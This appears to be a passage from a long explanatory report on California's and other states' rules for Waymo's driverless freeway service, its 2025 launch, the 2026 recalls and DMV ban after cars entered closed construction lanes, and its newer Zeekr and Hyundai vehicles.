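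To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it fixed the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rules set no minimum mileage for this, so a company could need 25,000 miles to add freeways the first time but no set number to return to them after a failure. This flexibility is reasonable when the fault is narrow, such as a mapping error that engineers can correct and check in a day. When the cause is less certain, whether it is reasonable depends largely on what evidence the DMV asks for.

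A company that withdraws from freeways on its own initiative keeps them on its permit unless the DMV removes them. None of the seven listed changes would require it to apply again before returning, although the department could intervene in other ways.

### Permission to charge for rides

A robotaxi business in California needs a DMV permit and must also meet the requirements of the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, including limousines and ride-hailing. The DMV's 2026 rules did not change the commission's requirements, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling.

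Under a system the commission set up in 2020, a company needs the commission's own deployment permit to charge for driverless rides. It also has to file a passenger safety plan, which explains how it will protect passengers with no driver to help them. The plan might cover what happens if a rider falls ill or a stranger tries to get in. If the company makes a change that materially affects the plan, it has to file an update in an "advice letter", a formal filing that other parties can protest.

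In August 2023, the commission voted three to one to approve paid driverless rides by Waymo across San Francisco. In January 2024, Waymo filed an advice letter to expand its service to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco. Several local governments objected, but the commission's staff approved the expansion on 1 March 2024. The approval covered freeways and speeds of up to 65 mph.

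Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, about 20 months later. It had legal permission throughout, so its own validation or business plans must have determined the timing. A company's permits are therefore a poor guide to what its cars are doing.

The two agencies can also approve a new area at different times. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger operating area for Waymo in northern and southern California, but the company still needed the commission's agreement to charge for rides in the added places. Driverless cars could therefore be legal in a county before anyone there could book one.

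### Arizona, Texas and Florida

Other states where Waymo operates ask for much less.

| State | What a company needs to start driverless service | Separate approval for a new road type or model | Minimum test miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | DMV and utilities commission permits | Yes, from the DMV and sometimes the commission | 25,000 for an amendment |
| Arizona | A written statement about the vehicles and a plan for police | No | None |
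| Texas | State authorisation, based largely on the company's own statements | No | None |
| Florida | No special permit, but the vehicles must meet legal conditions, including insurance | No | None |

In Arizona, an operator states that its vehicles can obey traffic law, meet federal standards or have an exemption, and come to a safe stop if the system fails. The state can still intervene after an accident. In March 2018, eight days after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Governor Doug Ducey suspended the company's testing in Arizona.

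Texas has become somewhat stricter. Since 2026, a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, has required companies to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department for commercial driverless service. The department can suspend or restrict a company that endangers the public, but an authorised company doesn't need further approval to add a freeway. Florida's law is less strict than Texas's, and it stops cities from adding their own rules for autonomous vehicles.

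State law did not require a supervised stage in Dallas or Tampa, so Waymo was following its own policy when it put specialists in its cars there before removing them. Without that requirement, companies can move faster, because they can match their testing to the change and don't have to wait for an official. But the public relies on the company's judgement until something goes wrong. It is hard to tell whether California's approach leads to fewer crashes, because Waymo uses much the same stages in all four states.

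### An Ojai on a freeway in a new county

Suppose Waymo's deployment permit covers the Jaguar I-PACE on streets and freeways in several California counties, and Waymo wants an Ojai to carry paying riders on a freeway in a county outside that area. The new model and the new area both require an amendment. Driving on a freeway doesn't, because the permit already covers freeways, and neither does the speed if it stays within the approved limit.

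If Waymo's driverless testing permit covers neither the Ojai nor the county, the process would look like this:

| Step | Who approves it | Who is at the wheel | Can Waymo charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 25,000 miles under the drivered testing permit | DMV, through the existing permit | A specialist | No |
| Test without a driver (optional) | DMV, which must first modify the driverless testing permit | Nobody | No |
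| Amend the deployment permit | DMV | Nobody, once approved | Not yet in the new county |
| Update the passenger safety plan, if needed, and extend the paid service area | Utilities commission | Nobody | Yes, once approved |

Waymo would also have to certify that the Ojai meets federal vehicle safety standards, or show that it has an exemption. It would need to give police and fire crews a plan for dealing with the vehicle. To run trips to an airport, it would need the airport's permission.

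The rules don't require a separate 25,000 miles for each change, so one set could apparently support both the new model and the new county. They also don't say Waymo has to drive those miles in an Ojai. The miles must cover the intended ODD, which doesn't include the vehicle. Read literally, that requirement might let Waymo count miles in a Jaguar towards approval of a minivan with different sensors, though the DMV would have good reason to refuse.

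## How did Waymo move from supervised freeway testing to paying riders?

Waymo did not carry paying riders on freeways until 12 November 2025, although California had allowed it to charge for driverless freeway trips since March 2024 and Arizona required no separate approval. Avoiding freeways made its service slower. Lee (2025) recounts in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* that a YouTuber raced a Waymo against a Tesla over 21 miles of the Phoenix area in 2023. The Tesla took Interstate 10 and arrived in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo stayed on surface streets and took nearly 55.

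### The supervised miles

By 2013, the Google project that became Waymo had a system that could drive on freeways while an employee supervised, according to Lee. The company took more than another decade to remove the supervisor. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told reporters that freeway driving was "very easy to learn but very hard to master" at scale and without a human backup, as quoted in Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars*.

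A hypothetical example shows why scale matters. If a system needs help once every 10,000 freeway miles, a person who drives that far in a year will have to step in about once, and will probably think the system is excellent. A fleet that covers 100,000 freeway miles a day will need help about ten times a day, with nobody in the driver's seat to provide it.

Waymo announced on 8 January 2024 that it would start driving on Phoenix freeways with the driver's seat empty. It based the decision on "millions of miles" of freeway driving with a specialist present, in both cars and Class 8 trucks, the heaviest class on American roads (*From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing*, 2024). Waymo had also gradually increased its freeway testing in passenger cars over the previous year.

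Waymo did not say how many of the miles came from trucks, which makes the total harder to interpret. A truck's recordings are useful for learning how other drivers merge, brake and cut in. They are much less useful for learning how a Jaguar should merge and brake, because a loaded truck accelerates slowly, takes longer to stop and carries its sensors in different places. The year of tests in passenger cars probably provided more relevant evidence, but Waymo gave no mileage for it.

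### Employees first, in three cities

Waymo then opened driverless freeway rides to its own staff, one area at a time.

| Area | Start of employee rides | Time until the public opening |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Announced 8 January 2024 | About 22 months from the announcement |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 12 August 2024 | 15 months |
| Los Angeles | Announced around the end of January 2025 | About nine and a half months |

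The Phoenix stage was slightly shorter than the table suggests, because a spokesperson said in January 2024 that employees would begin riding "in the coming weeks", according to Popular Science's *Waymo plans to put autonomous taxis on freeways ‘in the coming weeks’*.

When Waymo extended the rides to San Francisco that August, it cited its successful testing in Phoenix. It still planned to start with only a handful of cars, outside rush hour, as Hope (2024) reported in *Waymo Starts Driverless Rides on San Francisco Freeways*. Waymo's map of the new service showed a trip across the city taking 20 minutes by freeway instead of 40.

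Waymo began carrying the public in Los Angeles in November 2024, on surface streets only. It later announced that staff would start using the freeways, but gave no date for taking paying passengers on them. Its fleet in the city was about 100 cars at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is getting ready to tackle Los Angeles’ freeways*.

Waymo opened all three areas to the public on the same day, so whichever started last had to have the shortest employee stage. The shrinking intervals therefore don't show that each city needed less testing than the one before. The Los Angeles figure is the most informative because it shows that Waymo considered less than ten months enough in a city where it could draw on experience from two others. Even that was several times longer than the employee stage in Denver, which later lasted about two months.

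### Why freeways counted as new

Freeways are in some ways easy to drive on because they have no intersections and few pedestrians. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry et al., 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, compared human crash rates on freeways and surface streets in five areas where Waymo operates or planned to. It found that crashes with a reported injury were 1.7 to 2.8 times as frequent per mile on surface streets as on freeways, and fatal crashes were 1.2 to 5.3 times as frequent.

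People don't crash more often on freeways than on the roads Waymo already used, but a mistake by Waymo's system could do more harm there, and human drivers set a harder standard to beat. Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo software engineer, said that higher speeds make collisions more severe, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

Higher speeds also leave less time to avoid a collision. Waymo's engineers said their sensors could detect objects up to three football fields away, or about 900 feet, according to *Waymo is hitting the highway*. A car at 65 mph covers that distance in about nine and a half seconds. If it brakes firmly, at 0.3 g, it needs around 470 feet to stop, compared with 70 feet at 25 mph. It therefore has about four and a half seconds to recognise a stationary obstacle and start braking. It may have less in practice, because it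 may not identify an object as soon as it detects one, and a dark tyre on the road is harder to make out than a parked truck.

Merging adds another time limit. A cautious car can wait for a bigger gap at a city junction, but on a ramp it has to find a gap and match the traffic's speed before the lane runs out. If it stops, it has to join fast traffic from a standstill.

Freeway drivers may also give misleading signals. Government Technology reported that during a press ride on Highway 101 shortly before the launch, a Waymo came up behind a food truck whose left indicator was flashing. The car waited several seconds for the truck to change lanes, then signalled and passed it on the left. The truck's driver was holding a phone to his ear. The car handled this well, but one press ride is weak evidence of how it would perform over millions of miles.

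Stopping safely is also harder on a freeway. On most city streets, a car with a fault can reach the kerb within seconds. On a freeway, Waymo's cars aim to take an exit and find a safe place on a nearby road, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). If the next exit is two miles away, a faulty car has to keep driving for nearly two minutes at 65 mph, so Waymo tested whether its backup computer could take the car to an exit after the main one failed. Nick Pelly, a senior director of engineering, compared this to a person suddenly losing half their vision and brain capacity and still driving safely.

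The same problem limits what remote staff can do. A car that needs their advice can often stop and wait for it on a quiet street, but in a live freeway lane it either keeps driving at speed while it waits or obstructs the traffic behind it.

Kreitmann also said that construction and police activity can differ on freeways. Road crews may close or shift lanes for miles, so a car has to follow cones that contradict its map while travelling at speed close to workers. Police may block a ramp or hold back several lanes of traffic after a crash. Construction zones were central to the failures that halted Waymo's freeway service in 2026.

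Waymo avoided some of the risk through its choice of routes. Kreitmann said a car might take surface streets instead of the freeway in heavy rain. That is sensible, but a storm can also begin when the car is already on the freeway, so Waymo still had to prepare its cars for wet freeways.

### Staged hazards and highway police

Waymo used the same software and sensors on freeways as in cities, Insurance Journal reported. The type of road was therefore the main change, and Waymo could concentrate on whether its existing system coped at higher speeds.

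Much of that work followed a method that Waymo (2022) had described three years earlier for testing how well its cars avoid collisions. Staff act out a dangerous scene on a closed course, such as Castle, the company's 113-acre site. Engineers then vary the recording in simulation to make it more likely that the car will need to swerve or brake hard.

Kreitmann said that for freeways, the engineers replayed real and staged events and invented some scenes entirely. The tests included merging, according to Roads & Bridges' *Waymo Expands Self-Driving Robotaxi Service to Highways in Three U.S. Cities*, and transitions between freeways and surface streets, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Waymo also showed reporters videos of its cars dealing with flooding, animals running across the road and other vehicles hydroplaning (sliding on a film of water).

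Kreitmann told the reporters that Waymo had studied these cases deeply and made sure its system "can handle them all". These were hazards the company had already thought of, and it needed real freeway miles to find the others.

The expansion also required Waymo to work with the police forces that patrol the freeways, the California Highway Patrol and the Arizona Department of Public Safety, according to a CNBC report cited by Roads & Bridges. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reported that Waymo and the Highway Patrol had developed protocols for driverless freeway operation.

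In its launch announcement, Waymo mentioned close collaboration with safety officials but did not say what they had agreed. A useful protocol would presumably tell an officer how to get an empty car to pull over, whom to call if it has stopped in a lane and how to move it. *Waymo Is Officially Hitting the Highway* reports that earlier in 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a driverless car for an illegal U-turn and found that their citation books had no box for "robot". A stop like that would be more dangerous on a freeway, where the officer and any passengers would be next to fast traffic.

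However, Waymo's cooperation with the police was not an independent test of its cars, because officers can help a company plan for breakdowns without knowing how often they will happen.

### The opening on 12 November 2025

Waymo first offered paid freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, to riders who had opted in to trying its new features. It also began serving San José's airport the same day. The freeway service ran around the clock. Riders could not insist on a freeway route, because Waymo matched them with one only when it was "meaningfully faster", according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

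Waymo controlled who was eligible and which trips used a freeway, so it could limit its driverless freeway miles and increase them gradually without setting aside a separate fleet. It had about 1,000 cars in the Bay Area, 700 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, far more than the handful it had started with in San Francisco.

A spokesperson told Baron that the cars would follow the flow of traffic while staying at or below 65 mph, though one "might go to say, 68". Lee pointed out that human drivers speed so often that a car obeying the limit could move much more slowly than those around it. Waymo had to let its cars either speed somewhat or drive more slowly than surrounding traffic, and it mostly chose the slower speed. The slower speed makes any crash less severe but gives other drivers more reason to change lanes around the car.

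Waymo's other co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that giving up control might worry passengers more at 65 mph than at lower speeds, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Employee rides were unlikely to show whether she was right, because people who work for a robotaxi company are probably less nervous than most passengers.

### What Waymo published about its freeway record

Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) again cited "millions of miles" on freeways, this time with employees and their guests in all three areas. It did not report the exact total, how many of the miles were driverless, or how often the cars had crashed, stopped in a lane or needed help.

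Waymo's published safety comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. With data up to December 2025, the company counted 170.7 million driverless miles and estimated that its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It explained that it had "limited miles on freeways" and planned to report them separately once it had enough for a statistical comparison.

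Some information about freeway failures may be in the crash reports that Waymo has to file with the federal road safety regulator, or in the disengagement reports that companies testing in California had to file with the DMV. But calculating a crash rate also requires knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove.

Waymo had a fair statistical reason for holding back a comparison. Scanlon and colleagues calculated how many freeway miles an automated system would need to drive before the difference between its crash rate and the human rate became statistically significant. The ranges below reflect differences between the five areas and assume an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

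| True improvement on human drivers | Miles needed, police-reported crashes | Miles needed, fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% fewer crashes | 21 to 75 million | 8.4 to 21.4 billion |
| 75% fewer crashes | 1.8 to 6.5 million | 0.7 to 1.9 billion |

A few million miles might therefore have been enough to confirm a very large reduction in police-reported crashes. However, the researchers advise against relying on these crashes, because people fail to report many minor ones. For deaths, Waymo would have needed at least a hundred times as many miles, unless "millions" meant far more than it usually does.

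Crashes that set off an airbag fall in between, at about one every 2.8 million miles for human drivers on Phoenix freeways. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, Waymo would have needed to drive about three times that distance, or 8.4 million miles, without such a crash.

A good record in minor crashes doesn't show that a driverless system can avoid fatal ones. Front-to-rear collisions made up 45 to 53% of police-reported freeway crashes in the areas that Scanlon and colleagues studied, but only 9 to 23% of fatal ones. Crashes involving a single vehicle or a pedestrian made up a much larger share of fatal crashes than of police-reported crashes overall. A system that is very good at keeping its distance from the car in front could avoid most of the common crashes without being any better at avoiding the rare ones that kill people.

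Waymo could still have published its freeway mileage and incident count, with a warning that the numbers were small. Outsiders could then have judged how much evidence the company had when it began taking paying riders on freeways, though the figures would not have proved the service safe.

### Objections at the launch

Dave Cortese, a California state senator who represents much of Santa Clara County, accused Waymo of taking "a tremendous risk" by expanding as fast as it could with as little local control as possible. He told Baron that the company was risking "the ultimate tragedy". Cortese had not yet learned of the freeway plan and was talking about Waymo's expansion in general. He also believed Waymo was trying to be everywhere before a death turned the public against it, and he pointed to the anger in San Francisco after one of its cars killed a popular shop cat.

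Cortese's complaint was partly about who should decide. California leaves robotaxi regulation to the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission, and better test results would not give local officials more say. His charge of haste is harder to sustain for freeways, because Waymo had carried its own staff on them for up to 22 months.

David Canepa, a San Mateo County supervisor who had opposed Waymo but came to support it, was less hostile. He said the cars had caused no problems in his county, but he was "torn" about seeing them on freeways and wanted the company to keep its safety record clean.

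Waymo's general answer to safety concerns was that its cars had driven about 100 million miles without a driver and were five times safer than human-driven ones. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicles, thought the company could credibly claim to be on track to become safer than human drivers. But he said it had not driven enough miles to claim fewer deaths, and that its frequent software changes made past results a less certain guide to future ones. He added that low-speed miles "don't necessarily predict what happens at high speeds".

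Koopman's last point was the most relevant to the launch, and Waymo's own research largely supports it. Scanlon and colleagues insisted on separate benchmarks for freeways because an average for all roads would make an automated system look safer on freeways than it was. Waymo's better reply to Koopman was its freeway driving with employees, but it had published too little about those miles for anyone to check. Shortly before the launch, Mawakana had said she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies were transparent about safety, a condition Waymo had not yet met on freeways.

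## Why did specialists return to the freeway in 2026?

Waymo went back to using specialists for its freeway driving because its driverless cars kept entering lanes that road crews had closed, even after two rounds of fixes. The company had carried paying riders on freeways for five months before the first such incident it listed in a federal filing. By the end of November 2026, it had listed 24 incidents and restricted its own freeway driving three times. California had also barred it from running cars on the state's freeways without someone at the wheel.

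### From Phoenix ramps to Bay Area cones

Waymo described the spring incidents in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. One version is dated 17 June, and Waymo amended it on 2 July. Waymo owns all the recalled cars and repairs the fault by installing new software rather than sending them to a garage.

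On 11 April, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. The road works were planned, so information about them existed before the cars set out. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews such events, began meeting on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including better awareness of freeway closures. Waymo did not say how wide the restriction was or when it ended.

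On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes where crews were at work, this time by driving between the cones that marked the lanes as closed. A passenger, Elliot Slade, had a similar experience that month, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. He recalled construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

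The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again until Waymo could find and address the root causes. Riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami lost their freeway trips, which had begun in Miami only that month.

Waymo's Safety Board, the executives who approve releases, discussed the problem on 1 June and asked for more information. On 8 June it decided on a recall, which NHTSA lists as reported on 12 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system, all capable of driving on freeways without a human driver.

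### Two causes, several repairs

Waymo said that in some cases the automated driving system failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much priority to avoiding some other freeway hazard. Waymo did not identify those hazards, but a plausible example is a stopped truck that the car gets around by driving through a gap in the cones. Waymo joined the two causes with "and/or", so it isn't clear how many of the seven Bay Area incidents each one explains.

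The causes need different fixes. Better information about planned closures would help a car that doesn't recognise a closure, but it might not help one that detects the cones and still treats the closed lane as the safer choice. Waymo only outlined the remedy in its June version. The amended version is detailed enough to match each change to a problem.

| Problem | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|
| A planned closure lies on the car's route | Operational changes to identify the closure and reduce the chance of entry |
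| The car fails to recognise a construction zone | Software that recognises freeway construction zones better |
| The car gives priority to another hazard | Software that ranks construction zones more appropriately |
| The car may already be inside a zone | Lower speed, a better response to emergency vehicles and more scope for remote staff to help |

The measure in the last row limits the harm if the others fail. It was a sensible precaution, and it suggests that Waymo did not expect the new software to keep every car out.

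Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and had it on every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, 38 days after the Bay Area incidents.

### Between 25 June and late July

Paying riders seem to have waited longer. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July, and *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) also dates it to late July. For nearly five weeks before then, Waymo was using freeways in some form, apparently without a general public service.

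Waymo did not state in its filing who was aboard during those weeks. It could have used specialists, carried employees with the driver's seat empty, sent out empty cars, or admitted a few members of the public at a time. The filing covers driverless operation, and Waymo did not mention specialists in it. Waymo had also opened freeways to its own staff first in 2024 and 2025. Employee-only rides are therefore the most likely explanation, but this is an inference. The documented return of specialists came in November.

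The interval was only five weeks, whoever was aboard. Employees in Phoenix had ridden on freeways for about 22 months before the public could. A repair to one behaviour needs less testing than a whole new type of road, but Waymo had a limited number of closures in those five weeks on which to check whether the repair had worked.

### The November incidents

In September, Austin became the fifth area where Waymo offered freeway rides. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

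The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a traffic break, in which the California Highway Patrol (CHP) drives in front of traffic to slow all the lanes. The car tried to get past. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, wrote that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, described footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

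The I-280 incident was a different kind of failure because it involved moving police vehicles rather than a line of cones. Most drivers would have understood what the police were doing. Waymo's June software had improved how its cars responded to emergency vehicles when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. That improvement would not have applied if the car on I-280 detected no such zone, though Waymo hasn't confirmed this.

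On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, using its power to act immediately against an imminent hazard. It cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said the November incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions after 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). He did not specify whether the DMV or Waymo had imposed those restrictions.

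Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all five areas the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The DMV had authority only in California, so Waymo's decision to stop in Arizona, Florida and Texas was voluntary. The company told Kelety that freeway testing would continue with specialists behind the wheel, but did not say how long the suspension would last.

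Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, on 19 November, covering 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, which Rivers took to be the whole driverless fleet. The filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Including the sixth generation in the recall doesn't by itself show that any of those cars had entered a closed lane.

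The three entries on 9 November happened four days after the cars entered the closure near Burlingame and two days before the general halt. In May, Waymo had restricted freeway driving within a day of the Bay Area incidents. It may have imposed narrower, unannounced limits in early November, but if so, they did not prevent the three entries on 9 November.

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, for cars that did not respond properly to police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had finished updating its cars for that problem on 6 November.

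The two recalls are easy to confuse. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, said that Waymo had already sent software to its fleet to address the problems behind the California ban. He thought the cars might return to freeways sooner than people expected. However, the completed update dealt with hand signals. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes and was keeping the cars away from the hazard in the meantime, as it had after its flooding recall.

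### Whether specialists may still test in California

News reports differ on how much the DMV prohibited. KQED described a restriction on operating or testing Waymo's "autonomous vehicles" on freeways, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* also reported that the company could not test there. A car with a specialist at the wheel is still an autonomous vehicle under California's rules, so these descriptions would rule out supervised testing too. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reported that Waymo might test with safety drivers outside California.

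According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, the DMV restricted Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. CBS News and Kelety reported that the ban covers operating or testing "driverless" vehicles. California issues a third permit for tests with a driver in the seat, and the DMV did not mention restricting it.

Judging by which permits the DMV named, supervised freeway testing appears to remain legal in California, though the text of the order could contain a further condition. A ban would also be odd, because the department is demanding evidence of better freeway performance and supervised testing is the safest way to collect it on those freeways. It is less certain whether Waymo is testing there, because the company has confirmed that supervised testing continues but has not said where.

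Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. These situations include much more than closed lanes, so a fix for cones alone would probably not be enough.

### Waymo's reply

Waymo pointed out that the construction zone encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It called them "largely isolated incidents" and said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. In a statement to Engadget (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*), it described the new recalls as standard steps in refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving environments.

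Waymo also claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes overall than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury, according to Potter. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often "can't understand context", WFTV reported.

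These figures don't resolve the DMV's concern. Waymo's earlier safety comparison excluded freeways because the company had driven too few miles on them, and if the newer percentages use the same method, they exclude freeways too. Construction crews are also a tiny share of the people Waymo's cars pass, so even a large increase in the risk to them might barely change the overall crash rate.

The 11 closed-lane incidents that Waymo listed from 1 October to 9 November are "isolated" in the sense that they are rare relative to its number of rides. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, or about 2.9 million over those 40 days. But most rides probably never come near a freeway closure. A better measure would be the share of closures that the cars handled wrongly, compared with the same share for human drivers, who also drive into road works by mistake. Without that comparison, it is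 difficult to call the incidents isolated, because they repeat a problem that had already caused a recall.

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher who had questioned Waymo's freeway evidence at the launch, welcomed the ban. He called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and said the incidents were concerning.

### Why long testing missed the problem

Waymo has not explained why its tests failed to reveal the problem before the public launch, so the reason can only be inferred from the dates, the incident counts and the two causes the company gave in June.

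Waymo had discussed construction zones publicly as early as 2022, so surprise is not a good explanation for the specialists' return. The company knew about the hazard in general but had not found the particular ways its cars would mishandle it.

Part of the reason is probably that these failures are rare. If a car mishandles one freeway closure in 500, a test programme that meets 200 closures has about a 67% chance of seeing no failures, while a public fleet that meets 250 closures a day will have one failure every two days on average. These numbers are invented, but they show how software could look faultless in testing and still cause regular trouble for a highway patrol. Waymo's first employee rides on San Francisco's freeways, with a handful of cars outside rush hour, would have met far fewer closures than the later public service.

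The rarity of closures is a weaker explanation for what happened in November, because by then Waymo knew exactly what to look for. It could have deliberately sent cars to closures or recreated them on its closed course, and may have done both. Either the tests of the June software did not resemble the closures that caused problems in the autumn, or Waymo accepted a failure rate that still produced regular incidents across a large fleet.

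Closures also change from one day to the next. A crew can close a ramp overnight that was open on every earlier test, and may move the cones the following evening. Thousands of miles on the same freeway provide little evidence about how the cars will handle a new layout. Hawkins noted that Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps as well as on their sensors. If the map shows an open lane but cones block it, the system has to give more weight to its sensors.

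This explanation fits the Phoenix incidents fairly well, because the closures were planned and the cars drove past the signs. One of Waymo's repairs was to identify planned closures better, which suggests that the information had not reached the cars or had not affected their routes. The explanation fits the Bay Area incidents less well, because those cars had cones in front of them and Waymo blamed at least some of the entries on how the system ranked competing hazards.

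That ranking may be the most revealing part of the recall. Braking hard or stopping in a live freeway lane is itself dangerous, so it makes sense for the software to look for a way around trouble. Engineers could test how well the car avoids a stopped vehicle and how well it keeps out of a coned lane, and get good results on both. The failure might appear only when the car encounters both at once and the free space is in the closed lane. There are a great many such combinations, and each is much rarer than its parts.

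The choice of measurements could also have hidden the problem. A car that drives the length of an empty closed lane without hitting anything doesn't raise Waymo's predicted collision rate, and none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision. Waymo also scores compliance with the rules of the road, which should register the violation, but it may have given less weight to violations without a crash when it decided to launch.

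Specialists might also have made these failures harder to study, because an alert person who sees cones ahead will probably take the wheel before it is clear which lane the car would take.

The incidents also came in clusters. The table lists 24, but Waymo also referred to "other events" in its June filing, so the true number is higher.

| Date | Place | Cars that entered closures |
|---|---|---|
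| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| 1 October to 6 November | Probably includes the three cars on US 101 | 8 |
| 9 November | Not reported | 3 |

If the eight autumn incidents include the three on US 101, then 18 of the 24 happened on four days. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a cone layout that misleads one is likely to mislead the next, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at the same cones and most get through.

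Repeated errors of this kind make the 3/n calculation less reliable, because it treats each mile as independent. A hundred error-free trips through one well-marked closure show little about how the car would handle a badly marked one. The clustering also points to a failure outside the car. After the first vehicle enters a closure, the company could keep the others away, but only if a person or system notices quickly. Waymo made operational changes in the spring, but three cars still entered the closure near Burlingame.

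Remote staff are poorly placed to prevent this. Hawkins argued that delay is a serious problem at freeway speeds, where a car has fractions of a second to respond. The connection adds less delay than the time a person needs to understand the scene. At 65 mph, a car travels about 14 feet in the 150 milliseconds a message typically takes to reach an American centre, but nearly 480 feet in the five seconds a person might need.

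Fleet growth made all of this more visible. In May 2025, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles that had run software from before November 2024. The December 2025 recall covered about 3,000, and the latest covers 4,488. These figures are only rough guides to fleet size because recalls define their populations differently. The freeway service had also spread from three areas to five. More cars in more places encounter more closures, so incidents increase even if the software stays equally good.

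Waymo's growth makes it hard to judge whether the June remedy worked. The company listed 13 incidents over 38 days in the spring and only slightly fewer in the autumn, 11 over 40 days. But if its cars met twice as many closures in the autumn, the number of incidents per closure fell by more than half. Waymo could settle the question by publishing its freeway miles and the number of closures its cars encountered. The total still matters more than the rate to road crews, because a larger fleet sends more cars past their cones.

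Growth can't explain why the fault existed. Waymo has had a similar problem on surface streets. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall's software update had failed. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations had occurred after Waymo reported that the update was in place. In both cases, the company tested a repair, installed it across the fleet and then saw the same kind of behaviour again.

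Specialists could help Waymo test its next repair if it deliberately sends them to closures. About 3,000 encounters without a failure would be enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. A few dozen cars could reach that number in weeks if each met several closures a night. The cars would need to meet different closures, with varied signs, cone layouts and traffic, and Waymo would have to count every early takeover as a possible failure until it had shown otherwise.

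## What had to be tested again for the Zeekr and Hyundai vehicles?

When Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 for driving into freeway construction zones, it left out every vehicle with its newest hardware. It told the regulator that the vehicles outside the recall "are not capable of driverless freeway operation", and did not claim that the new hardware had solved the problem. Seven months after it began selling freeway rides, Waymo was running newer vehicles that it did not allow onto freeways without a driver.

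The newer vehicle in public service is the Ojai, an electric minivan made by the Chinese company Zeekr. Waymo is also testing the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Both use Waymo's sixth-generation Driver, while its older Jaguar I-PACEs use the fifth. Much of what Waymo had learned about traffic still applied to the new vehicles, but it had to check again how well each one senses its surroundings, stops, copes with faults and looks after passengers.

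### The two sets of hardware

The two generations use the same three main kinds of sensor: cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| | Fifth generation, on the Jaguar I-PACE | Sixth generation, on the Ojai |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 23 |
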